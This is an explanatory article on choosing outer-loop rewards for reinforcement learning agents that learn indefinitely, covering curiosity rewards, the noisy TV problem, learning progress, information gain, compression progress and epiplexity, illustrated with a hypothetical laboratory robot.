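# Designing a reward that makes an endlessly learning agent learn what people find useful

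## What is an outer-loop reward, and why does an agent that never stops learning need one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error from the consequences of their actions, an outer-loop reward is the signal or objective that determines which learning earns a program its reward. Most such programs learn one task, and then their makers switch the learning off. A program that keeps learning for as long as it runs could at any moment be learning any of a vast number of things, most of them useless, and researchers have not agreed on what should guide the choice.

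Suppose a biology laboratory buys a robot assistant and keeps it for ten years. On its first day, the robot can carry trays and read labels. The people in the lab would like it to learn their protocols, then the quirks of their equipment, then which cell cultures tend to fail, and perhaps eventually something about cells that none of them know, but nobody can write out that list in advance.

### The parts of a learning agent

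The robot's program is the agent, and everything outside the program is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a reading from a scale, and picks an action, such as moving an arm or asking a question. The environment then returns a new observation and a single number, the reward. A designer might set the reward to 1 when an experiment works and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

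Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, described four parts of such an agent in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). The policy chooses an action based on the current situation. The value function predicts, as a number, how well things will go from here in the long run. Perception builds the agent's summary of its current situation. The world model, which Sutton prefers to call the "transition model", predicts what will follow from the agent's actions.

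The value function lets one distant reward guide a long stretch of behaviour. Sutton's example is chess. Only winning earns a reward, but capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the capture. This technique is called temporal difference learning. Suppose the robot's value estimate is 0.3 in the morning and 0.5 after it has noticed and replaced a spoiled reagent. No experiment has finished and the reward so far is zero, but the rise of about 0.2 already reinforces what the robot did. The learning signal is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value function and s and s′ are the situations before and after the step. Sutton gives the same account of a founder whose company may pay off in ten years.

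The world model, by contrast, learns without a reward. The agent predicts what will happen, sees what does, and corrects the prediction. It can do this for any subject, from the yield of an experiment to the pattern of dust on the windowsill. This gives it plenty to learn from, but the corrections alone don't show which subjects people find useful.

### Two meanings of "outer loop"

The process described so far is the inner loop, in which the agent learns from its own experience during its life. The outer loop determines what the agent is rewarded for learning. Researchers use the term "outer loop" for two rather different things.

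One kind of outer loop searches over reward functions. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet and colleagues (2020) gave their agent a "curiosity module", a small program that computes a substitute reward at every step. In the inner loop, the agent does ordinary reinforcement learning on that substitute. The outer loop, at what they call "evolutionary" scale, tries many candidate modules and looks for the one whose agents collect the most true reward over a whole lifetime, or do best in their last few trials. Natural evolution presumably did something similar when it gave animals hunger and curiosity. An engineer who ships a robot, dislikes its habits and rewrites the reward for the next model is doing this search by hand, with very few candidates.

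In the other meaning, which involves no search, the outer loop is the top-level objective within a single life, and it pushes another learning system to take in what the agent needs. Patel uses the phrase this way in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), where he imagines a language model that can use its own further training as a tool. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes would teach the model to teach itself well. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) uses a similar meaning, in which the outer loop finds new data and the inner loop trains on the data it has.

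The two can work together, since a search may produce the reward that then steers a single life. But a search over lifetimes needs the lifetimes to end so that somebody can score them, and if a reward function is bad, the search loses only the one agent it discards. A robot that spends ten years in one laboratory provides almost nothing to score, and in the meantime a flaw in its objective distorts everything it learns.

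### Where the reward comes from

An intrinsic reward, such as surprise or improvement in the agent's predictions, comes from the agent's own learning or knowledge. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, defines intrinsic motivations as processes that can drive an agent to acquire knowledge and skills when extrinsic motivations are absent. In a robot, extrinsic motivations measure how far it has met its user's goals.

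Baldassarre also distinguishes the two rewards by timing. Extrinsic reward marks something useful now, and the need for that thing comes back, as hunger does. Intrinsic reward marks something that may be useful later, and it tends to fade for good once the agent has learned it. The fading suits an endless learner because it gives the agent a reason to move on from subjects it has mastered. The delay is a problem, though, because the robot's intrinsic reward for learning how a new centrifuge behaves is the same whether or not anyone will ever use the centrifuge.

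A grounded reward comes from measured consequences in the world, such as an exam result or a health measure. Grounded and extrinsic rewards overlap but are not the same. If a biologist gives the robot's report a good mark, the reward is extrinsic but not grounded, because it rests on the biologist's opinion. If the reward depends on how many cells were alive on Friday, it is both extrinsic and grounded. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) bases its plan on grounded rewards.

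### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended learning is learning that continues to new tasks and knowledge with no fixed end point. For a long time people used the phrase without defining it. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines it in terms of a process that produces tokens over time, where a token may be a goal, a policy, a reward function or a stretch of behaviour. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which it produces a token that is new to that observer. The number of distinct tokens therefore grows without limit. The paper focuses mainly on open-ended agents whose goals come from such a process.

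This is a stronger requirement than continual learning. Abel and colleagues (2023) define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. Sigaud and colleagues object that an agent could meet this standard by switching forever among a finite set of policies, without producing anything new. They reserve the term "lifelong" for a separate property, not forgetting old skills while gaining new ones.

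Their definition allows trivial cases, as they point out. An undemanding observer would accept an agent whose goals are to count to 10, then to 11, then to 12, or one that aims at speeds ever closer to its top speed. One remedy is to require each new goal to be "interestingly new". Another is to require new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind, though they concede that the kinds can be trivial too. Whether an agent qualifies therefore depends heavily on the observer, whom the definition doesn't specify. For the laboratory robot, the natural candidates are the people who keep it running, and a reward would somehow have to stand in for their judgement.

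### Why something has to choose

A program with a narrow enough task needs none of this. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a checkers engine that has provably solved the game, so more learning cannot improve its win rate. Few settings are like checkers, because a deployed agent's actions change its surroundings, the surroundings also change on their own, people revise their goals, and situations arise that no training phase covered. The last of these follows from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is much richer than any agent within it can represent. Sutton used the same idea to explain why a new employee has to learn on the job, since nobody could have taught them all the particulars of the company and its clients in advance.

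Some commercial systems already learn while in use. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a model and collecting the data for the next one takes an hour and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that this learning led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with riders learn from live results, and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue. Learning after deployment worked well for both firms, but neither case helps much with choosing a reward, because each system had one job and an obvious number to raise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel observes that Cursor Tab pursues the same objective across all those requests,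 and that no model he knew of learned different kinds of things for different users.

Without an obvious number to maximize, an agent has more to learn than it ever could. Jiang and colleagues note that the set of facts about the world is infinite. They say research on continual learning looks for reliable ways to retrain a model on new data, but does not settle which data to find and use. A designer also can't just let the agent learn from whatever data arrives. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that shops online for its owner. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more, collects more data about Amazon's pages and gets better at using them. It keeps learning, but about a narrower range of things, and eventually it never looks anywhere else, even where prices are lower.

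Recording everything doesn't remove the need to choose what to learn either. Patel argues that people get better at their jobs by consolidating a handful of insights that bear on the work, not by recalling every day's transcript perfectly. He suspects that the obstacle to learning on the job may be the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors in training, more than the architecture. A robot with finite memory and a finite working day will inevitably learn some things at the expense of others, and if its designers don't choose the rule for which things it learns, the data it happens to encounter will determine them.

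### Sutton's answer

Patel asked Sutton what the reward function would be for a general, human-level agent that learns all its life, and whether it would be predicting the world or having some particular effect on it. Sutton replied that the reward function "is arbitrary". He said that in chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He added that there should also be a component for "your increasing understanding of your environment", which he described as a sort of intrinsic motivation.

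Calling the reward "arbitrary" makes sense when describing the learning algorithm, since temporal difference learning works the same way whether the reward counts nuts or checkmates. A theory of learning can therefore leave the reward unspecified, but the designer of the laboratory robot has to choose one. The added component helps by giving the robot a reason to keep learning when no one has set it a task, though Sutton did not say how to measure understanding or how much weight to give it against the rest of the reward. The big world hypothesis makes this omission more serious, because if the environment holds far more than the agent can represent, "understanding" it could mean understanding almost any part of it.

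Sutton's own account offers a partial defence, which is that the reward may not need to select what the agent learns. He says that the agent learns from all its data and that the reward is a small, though crucial, part of what the world model has to capture. But the reward still affects which data the agent gets, because it shapes the policy, and the policy picks the actions that determine which data arrive. For example, a robot that spends its nights watching the freezer will collect a lot of data about the freezer and learn to model it very well.

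### Could imitation get around the problem?

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a designer cannot get continual learning by skipping the reward and training a model to copy people, even though people already have some sense of what is worth learning. In his thought experiment, a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, goes from random play to skill over a million rounds of practice. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, is trained to predict the program's moves throughout. Then the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, are frozen. Byrnes says the transformer would not go on improving over the next ten million moves and surpass the best play in its training data. The original program improved because an update rule changed its weights millions of times. The frozen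 transformer would have to simulate all those changes in the temporary values it computes as it runs, while its own weights stayed fixed. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but in practice the only way to find out where millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead is to run them.

The main reply was that a language model can work out a new concept, explain it to itself in text and build on the explanation later, so a long enough record can substitute for changing the model's weights. Byrnes answered with the example of a model that had no linear algebra in its training data and was then given the textbooks. The model rereads the whole record for each word it produces, using a fixed number of processing layers. Byrnes doubts that it could get from matrices to eigenvectors within that limit, however many notes it had made. His critic agreed that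 the models of the time would fail such a test but thought that larger ones, with more reinforcement learning, might pass. According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment, so his answer is still a prediction.

A lifelong learner needs a reward whether Byrnes or his critic is right. If Byrnes is right, it needs a real update rule running throughout its life, and somebody has to decide what that rule improves. If his critic is right, the model still has to acquire the habit of writing notes that help it later, and the critic expected reinforcement learning to instil that habit, which also takes a reward. Patel's favoured technique uses a reward too, although it doesn't score individual steps from outside. It trains a base model to make the predictions that the same model makes after a long working session. In his picture of 2027, a user gives the week's work a thumbs up or a thumbs down,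 and this rating acts as a crude outer-loop reward, because the week's lessons go into the weights only after a thumbs up.

### Three demands

The designer of the laboratory robot therefore needs a reward that keeps the robot learning after it has mastered everything anyone has asked of it. The reward must be zero for noise, which is variation in data that follows no pattern and so cannot be used to predict new cases, like the flicker in a cheap sensor. Among the things the robot can learn, the reward must be higher for those that people find useful than for trivia, such as the exact rhythm of the freezer's compressor.

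Each of these demands is fairly easy to meet alone. A reward for surprise never runs out, but it can keep an agent watching static on a television. A reward for successful experiments keeps the robot on useful work, but gives it no reason to learn a technique the lab hasn't taken up yet. Usefulness is also hard to specify, because knowledge can become useful long after it is learned. If the robot spends a week learning how humidity skews the balance's readings, that knowledge is of no use until the lab takes on an assay that depends on it.

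## Why do rewards for learning draw an agent to noise, and can that be fixed?

The simplest way to reward learning is to pay the agent for being surprised. The worse its world model predicted the next observation, the more the agent earns. Write x for the current observation, a for the action and x′ for the observation that follows. The reward is then

r = −log p(x′ | x, a),

where p is the probability that the agent's world model gave to what happened. The technical name for this quantity is surprisal. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits, so an event to which the model gave a one-in-two chance pays 1 bit, a one-in-four event pays 2 bits, and a certainty pays nothing. Many programs use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation instead, which amounts to the same thing if the model treats its errors as a bell curve of fixed width.

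A bad prediction is meant to mark something the agent doesn't know yet, so rewarding prediction error should send the agent where its model is poor. As it collects data there, its model should improve, the reward should fall, and the agent should move on. This works surprisingly well in video games. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the score only for evaluation. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The agents even learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Game designers, unlike people who set up laboratories, lay out their work so that new sights and progress tend to come together, and Burda and colleagues suspected that this partly explains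 the agents' success.

### The television in the maze

Even a perfect model can fail to predict a random event. Burda and colleagues point out that the agent's average reward for such an event is then the event's entropy, which is the average number of bits of surprise in it. The agent will therefore seek out whatever has the most entropy. A predictable event can have the same effect if a poor learning algorithm, too small a model or missing information makes it look random to the agent.

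They had not seen this happen in the games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest away. With that reward alone, it never found the goal. With prediction error added to the reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes settled on reaching the goal.

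Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and it is much older than the experiment. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls rewarding a program for its prediction errors in 1990 and recognising by 1991 that such a system would concentrate on noise. One later fix had the agent predict only the features of the scene that its actions could affect, so static on a distant screen no longer earned a reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this fix fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own button presses then cause the noise.

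### Uncertainty that data can remove

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists the reasons a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar cases, or the event may be random. The model may also lack some information or be too simple for the task, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the shortage of similar cases is a good reason to explore, but the prediction error combines them all. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and randomness that no amount of data would remove aleatoric.

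For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The chance of heads on the first flip is 75%, so the expected surprisal is 0.81 bits. A flip contains 1 bit of chance if the coin is fair and none if it is two-headed, so on average 0.5 of the 0.81 bits are noise. The other 0.31 bits are information about which kind of coin it is. If the flip comes up tails, the coin must be fair and there is nothing more to learn, but an agent rewarded for surprisal still receives 1 bit of reward for every further flip.

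*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that this split holds generally for a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Expected surprisal equals the information gained about the world plus the entropy of the noise, and the noise term does not shrink as the learner learns about the world. All the fixes below are attempts to reward only the information gained.

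### Three streams of bits

Suppose the laboratory robot has no assigned task and can watch three things. Stream A is the flicker of a cheap sensor, which behaves like a series of fair coin flips. Stream B is a status light that repeats the four-step pattern on, off, off, on. Stream C is an unlimited table of random bits, where the robot can look up any entry and each entry always stays the same. The serial numbers on delivered bottles are somewhat like this, because no rule connects one with the next, but each bottle keeps its number.

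A reward for prediction error gives the robot 1 bit per flip on A, forever. On B, if the robot knows from the start that the pattern has four steps, it gets 1 bit for each step and nothing after that. On C, it gets 1 bit for each new entry and nothing for an entry it remembers, but the table never runs out of new entries. The robot will soon abandon B, the status light, and can spend the rest of its life on A or C, which reward it at the same rate.

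The obvious correction is to reward learning progress, meaning the improvement in the model and not its error:

r = log p_new(x′ | x, a) − log p_old(x′ | x, a),

where p_old is the model before it trains on the observation and p_new is the model afterwards. B pays 4 bits in all and then stops, which is what a designer would want. C is a different matter. When the robot memorises an entry, its probability for that bit goes from ½ to 1, and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½, or 1 bit. There is always another entry, so C pays 1 bit per memorised entry forever. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a method with a similar weakness. It would ignore a television that flipped at random among a few preset images, but could stay forever in front of one that stepped through an endless series of new ones.

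### Where to measure progress

Whether learning progress is safe on A depends on which data the designer uses to measure it. The formula above uses the observation that the model has just trained on, and training on a random event can raise the probability the model assigns to that event. The formula can then show progress even though one coin flip teaches the robot nothing about the next.

Suppose a learner watches a fair coin and keeps a single number, its estimated chance of heads, which it moves a fifth of the way towards each result. It starts at 0.5, sees heads and moves to 0.6. Measured on that same flip, its progress is log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits. If the next flip is tails, its probability for tails goes from 0.4 to 0.52, and it gets another 0.38 bits. The estimate keeps moving back and forth, and every move is rewarded, with an average of at least 0.26 bits per flip for as long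 as the flips continue. Measured on a fresh flip, however, the expected progress from the first update is ½ log₂ 0.6 + ½ log₂ 0.4 + 1, or about −0.03 bits, so the learner was rewarded for making its model slightly worse. A learner with more memory can get even more reward, such as a full bit for memorising that flip 4,017 was heads.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests this in a 30-by-30 grid where every cell shows a picture of 200 black-or-white pixels. The pictures in one half of the grid never change, while each visit to a cell in the other half brings a new random picture. Bhaskara and Wang let agents with different rewards wander for 35,000 steps, then measured how well the agents' models predicted the unchanging half. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended with an average error of 7.11. A model that guessed grey for every pixel would score about 7.07, so this agent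 had learned essentially nothing there. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress reached 2.94, which is much better but still worse than the 2.35 reached by an agent that wandered at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to progress on one sample being a very noisy measurement. The coin arithmetic suggests another cause, that each update also fits the sample it trains on.

Measuring on fresh data removes the reward from A. For C, the result depends on what counts as fresh. If the designer tests the robot only on entries it has never looked up, memorising earns nothing. If the test includes a second look at an old entry, memorising earns its bit again, which is correct under the formula because the prediction has improved. An engineer who trains a model once can settle what counts as fresh by holding back a test set, but a robot that learns for ten years can be tested only on whatever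 it meets next, and it has a good deal of control over that.

### Estimating the noise

Some fixes keep prediction error as the reward but subtract an estimate of how much of it is noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* does this with a network that predicts both the next observation and how widely that observation will vary.

Bhaskara and Wang derive their version from a more ambitious goal. After each update, they would like to reward the agent for the total fall in error over everything it has ever observed. Computing that at every step would take far too long. Over a whole lifetime, however, most of the terms cancel, because an observation's error after one update is also its error before the next one. What remains, for each observation, is the error when the agent met it minus the error at the end of training:

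r = e(x′ | θ now) − e(x′ | θ at the end),

where e is the prediction error and θ stands for the model's weights. Nobody knows the second term in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the error that is left just after each update. The critic has the easier job, since it only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict and not what the cell will show. It came within 5% of the true noise level of the random cells by step 400. The agent finished with an error of 1.86 and spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the unchanging half, against 43% for random wandering. An agent that received the true noise level from the experimenters reached 1.74.

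This repair works for A and B if the critic learns quickly enough, but the robot is still rewarded for C. The model can eventually predict a table entry perfectly, so the final error is zero and the robot receives the whole bit as reward. Such learning counts as success in the test, because the agents had to learn a set of fixed pixel patterns. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tried the method only on this grid.

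Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, subtract in the other direction. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, retrains the world model at regular intervals. A separate error model learns to predict how large the world model's error would have been before the latest retraining. The reward is

r = g(x, a) − ε(x′),

where g is the error model's prediction and ε is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on the new observation. The agent computes the reward before it trains on that observation, so this is progress on fresh data. On pure noise the old model and the current one do equally badly, and the reward is about zero.

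Hou and colleagues first tested Learning Progress Monitoring on handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. The noise-subtracting method described above took about 400 steps, and until then it gave different rewards for the two kinds of transition. Learning Progress Monitoring also scored highest in four of six Atari games. The team then added noise by replacing the screen with a random photograph whenever the agent chose to do nothing. Learning Progress Monitoring's score dropped by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, while the method that had scored highest in Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score there.

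When there is no noise to avoid, the method explores less than one that trains several models and rewards disagreement among them. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, it covered 76.5% of the possible situations, while the disagreement method covered 91.2%. With noise added, it covered 67.0% and the disagreement method 61.0%. It needs only a modest amount of computing, since it uses two networks rather than a whole collection. Hou and colleagues also prove that their reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, but the proof assumes that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere.

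By its formula, Learning Progress Monitoring should give no reward for a new entry of C, because neither the old model nor the current one can predict it. It would give a reward when the robot returns to an entry it memorised during the latest retraining. This makes the table less rewarding, but a robot can still keep collecting reward from it by reading every entry twice. None of the team's tests offered the agent an endless supply of facts to memorise.

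### Information gain

A more principled approach pays for the change in what the agent believes. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works, with a credence for each. Information gain is the fall in the uncertainty of that list:

r = Ent(w before) − Ent(w after),

where w is the list of credences and Ent is its entropy. For the coin in the drawer, the entropy starts at 1 bit. Heads lowers it to 0.92 and tails lowers it to zero, so the average gain is 0.31 bits, exactly the part of the surprisal that was not noise. Once the agent knows the coin is fair, no flip changes its credences and no flip pays.

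*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that pursues only this reward. In its most general form, the agent considers every random environment that a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. The paper shows that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it could never leave, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes.

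*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares the agent that seeks information gain with older knowledge-seeking agents, which seek observations they consider improbable. In a world without randomness, the older agents also end up seeking knowledge, because an observation can only be uncertain if the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true. But *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts them. A demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017) put a tile that emits random signals next to the agents' starting point in a small grid. The older agents stopped exploring and watched the tile incessantly, while the agent that sought information gain ignored it and explored the rest of the grid as usual.

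So information gain handles A and B. How it treats C depends on how the hypotheses describe the table. If every way of filling in the table counts as a separate hypothesis, each look-up rules out half of those that remain and earns a reward of 1 bit, forever. But the hypotheses in this theory may refer to the agent's whole history, so a single one can describe every look-up, with new entries as coin flips and old entries as repeats. Once an agent is confident of that hypothesis, further look-ups teach it almost nothing and earn almost no reward. This advantage depends entirely on someone having given the agent the right kind of hypotheses.

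Information gain is hard to compute. Aslanides and colleagues stress that these agents are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms. Engineers can approximate information gain with models that track their own uncertainty, but Hou and colleagues say these models require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to camera images.

### What a frozen model can compute

Large sequence models seem to offer a way to estimate information gain with less compute. A model trained on records from many simulated worlds will adapt its predictions to whatever record it is given without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. To measure how much an observation taught the model, one can compare its predictions when the observation is in the record with its predictions when the observation is masked. Elmoznino and colleagues asked which rewards designers could compute this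 way, and how close those rewards come to information gain.

They prove that no reward using a finite number of the model's predictions can equal the information gain on average in every environment. The proof constructs two families of environments that produce the same average reward, although the agent learns different amounts in them.

Their own proposal adds up the improvement in all later predictions, but some of that improvement doesn't come from learning how things work. If the robot sees that a door is open, it can better predict that the door will be open a second later, but it has learned nothing about how doors work. Ordinary learning progress has a different problem. It requires the model to take in an observation and then go back and predict that same observation from the earlier situation, and there is no general way to do this with a frozen model.

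When each trial is independent of the one before, as in many laboratory experiments, seeing one result helps to predict another only through what it reveals about the world. Progress on future data then never exceeds information gain on average, and progress on the observation just seen never falls below it. For example, suppose a learner starts with every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen 50 heads in 100 flips. On the next flip, progress on the flip itself is about 0.014 bits, twice the true information gain of about 0.007.

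Elmoznino and colleagues tested both rewards on three tasks of this kind: estimating an unknown curve from measurements that were noisier in some places than in others, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and working out the rules by which potions transform stones. In Mastermind without noise, surprisal did about as well as everything else. When they added a colour that scrambled the feedback, the agent trained on surprisal did worse than random guessing, and the same happened in the noisy versions of the other tasks. Both kinds of learning progress performed well throughout.

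Stream C fits this setting if we treat the whole table as the unknown, and an agent can earn either reward by learning it. The reward for progress on the entry just seen is 1 bit per new entry. The reward for progress on future data is positive only if the agent looks up the same entry again, so reading every entry twice would earn an average of half a bit per look-up.

The method also needs a model already trained on worlds like the one the agent will face, and it is poorly suited to an agent with a single long life. The context window is finite and in-context learning levels off as the record grows, so the model may still need occasional weight updates, much as Byrnes argued about frozen imitators. The agent also receives its reward only at the end of an episode, and the laboratory robot's episode lasts ten years.

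### Charging for memory

Most of the rewards so far fail on C because memory is free. The robot earns a bit for each entry it can recall and pays nothing for the space the entry takes up. Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress puts a price on that space. The agent stores everything it has ever observed and looks for the shortest program p that reproduces this history h. Its reward is the number of bits that a better program saves:

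r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h), with C(p, h) = length of p in bits.

Both programs have to reproduce the same history, and the length of a program includes everything it has memorised.

Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 steps of each stream. For B, it can replace 1,000 stored bits with a short rule, which earns a reward of several hundred bits when it finds the rule and nothing afterwards. For A, the program has to contain practically all 1,000 bits, whether they are called raw data or memories, so memorising saves nothing. The same is true of C, except that the robot is rewarded once for discovering that the table's entries never change, because the program then doesn't have to store repeated look-ups. In its full form, then, compression progress handles all three streams. Schmidhuber makes the same point about a robot with a camera, which can make no progress in a dark room, where everything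 is already compressible, or in front of a screen of white noise, where nothing ever will be.

But no general method can find the shortest program for a given history, so any real agent has to settle for the shortest one its own compressor can find. To measure an improvement, it also has to run both the old and new compressors over its entire history. The reward can then arrive long after the action that earned it, making it hard for the agent to work out what it did right. Schmidhuber's working versions took shortcuts. The 1991 version rewarded expected changes in a predictor, and the 1995 version rewarded the difference between the predictor's beliefs before and after an observation. Neither penalizes the size of the predictor, so the problem with C returns in a large neural network, which has plenty of room for table entries.

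The theory also doesn't specify what a particular learner can discover. A very short program can compute all the digits of π, but they look random to any statistical predictor with a limited window, so for that predictor they belong in the same category as stream A.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the learner's limits into the definition. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, take the one that minimises

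|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy, or how random they look to this learner.

A thousand coin flips have an epiplexity close to zero, because "every bit is a coin flip" is a very short program and a longer one does no better. All their bits count as randomness. A repeating pattern has low epiplexity and low entropy, since a short program predicts it completely. C also scores low by the exact definition. Storing an entry in the program takes at least as many bits as it saves, and if the data contain repeated look-ups, a short rule can copy the earlier answer. Copying assumes that the program has time to consult the record. If it doesn't, storing the table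 takes fewer bits overall, and every stored entry counts as structure.

Output from a good pseudorandom generator scores like A, even though a short program produced it, because no learner with a realistic time limit can find that program without the key. The same is true of well-encrypted text. Finzi and colleagues also measured three cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn for rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and only this rule showed high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, so the length of a rule is a poor guide to how much a learner can get out of its results.

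Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run. They take the model's loss on each piece of data just before training on it, subtract the final model's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences. This is the area under the loss curve above its final level. This sum has the same form as the lifetime total from which Bhaskara and Wang derived their reward, and it has the same weakness on C as that reward. If a network memorises each table entry when it first sees it, its loss on that entry falls from 1 bit to zero, and the estimate counts 1 bit of structure per entry. Finzi and colleagues warn that the estimate could be wrong when a model overfits, doing better on its training data than on new data. They also offer a more rigorous estimate, in which a second model learns from samples that the first one generates, but it typically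 takes two to ten times as long.

They designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and a lifelong agent would need to re-estimate it as its abilities grew. As a reward, it would at least steer the robot away from both the flickering sensor and the blinking light. But it is, in their word, "agnostic" about whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, so the cellular automaton rule 54 scores high even if nobody in the laboratory has a use for it.

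## Why is what can be learned not the same as what people find useful?

Penalizing memory use can stop the laboratory robot from earning endless reward on a table of random bits. But the table was an easy case, because its entries follow no pattern. The laboratory also has an endless supply of facts that follow patterns but that nobody needs. The pitch of the freezer's compressor drifts with the weather. The order of the coats on the hooks depends on who arrives first, which depends on the trains. The robot could discover both regularities, confirm them on fresh data and use them to compress its records, and even the most careful reward for learning would reward it for doing so. Trivia are facts and skills like these, which an agent can learn but nobody has a use for.

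### The argument from trivia

Every formula so far computes the reward from the agent's observations and its model of them. Two laboratories could buy identical robots that happen to record identical data, one to study yeast and the other to test freezers for a manufacturer. The drifting compressor hardly matters to the yeast laboratory, but it is what the freezer laboratory needs to know about. A reward computed only from the data and the model must be the same for both robots, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Refining the formula can't fix this, because its inputs don't include what each laboratory is trying to learn.

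Two real laboratories would never produce identical data, because people talk about yeast in one and freezers in the other. A good enough model of the robot's surroundings would therefore include a model of what people want. But the robot would still get the same reward per bit for learning what people want as for learning the order of the coats. Somebody would have to write a different reward, in which the value of everything else the robot learns depends on what people want.

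Philosophers disagree about whether a truth can be trivial in itself or only relative to somebody's interests. Those who think it depends on interests can point to maps. A street map leaves out nearly everything that is true about a city, and a map for cyclists is no truer than a map for sewer engineers. No map is complete, and we can't rank maps without asking who will use them. Those on the other side can reply that trivial truths look as good as important ones only if we count sentences. The number of grains in a salt cellar and the law of gravity each count as one truth, but the law covers every falling object there has ever been. If we measure truths by how much of the world they cover, the number of grains counts for very little, and a learner that wanted as much truth as possible would ignore it regardless of anyone's interests.

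This second view excludes isolated facts, but it doesn't exclude rich structure that serves no purpose, such as the theory of a board game that nobody plays. It also excludes some facts that are useful. For example, the robot should know that one of the biologists is allergic to penicillin, even though that fact explains nothing else.

### Compression progress as a theory of interest

Schmidhuber holds a version of the second view, with compression as the measure. In his theory, an observation is beautiful to an observer if it has a short description given what that observer already knows. It is interesting while that description is still getting shorter, so interest is the rate of change of beauty. Someone choosing a song should therefore pick one with a regularity he is about to notice, rather than one he has just heard ten times in a row or one whose rhythm and harmony are entirely strange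 to him.

He applies the same account to jokes, paintings and physics. Newton's law of gravity is a few symbols long and shortens the record of every falling apple, and Einstein's theory saves more bits by explaining deviations that Newton's law did not. A scientist writes the new regularity down, while someone looking at a painting may only feel that things fit together. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the problems that other people set it. He acknowledges that he leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

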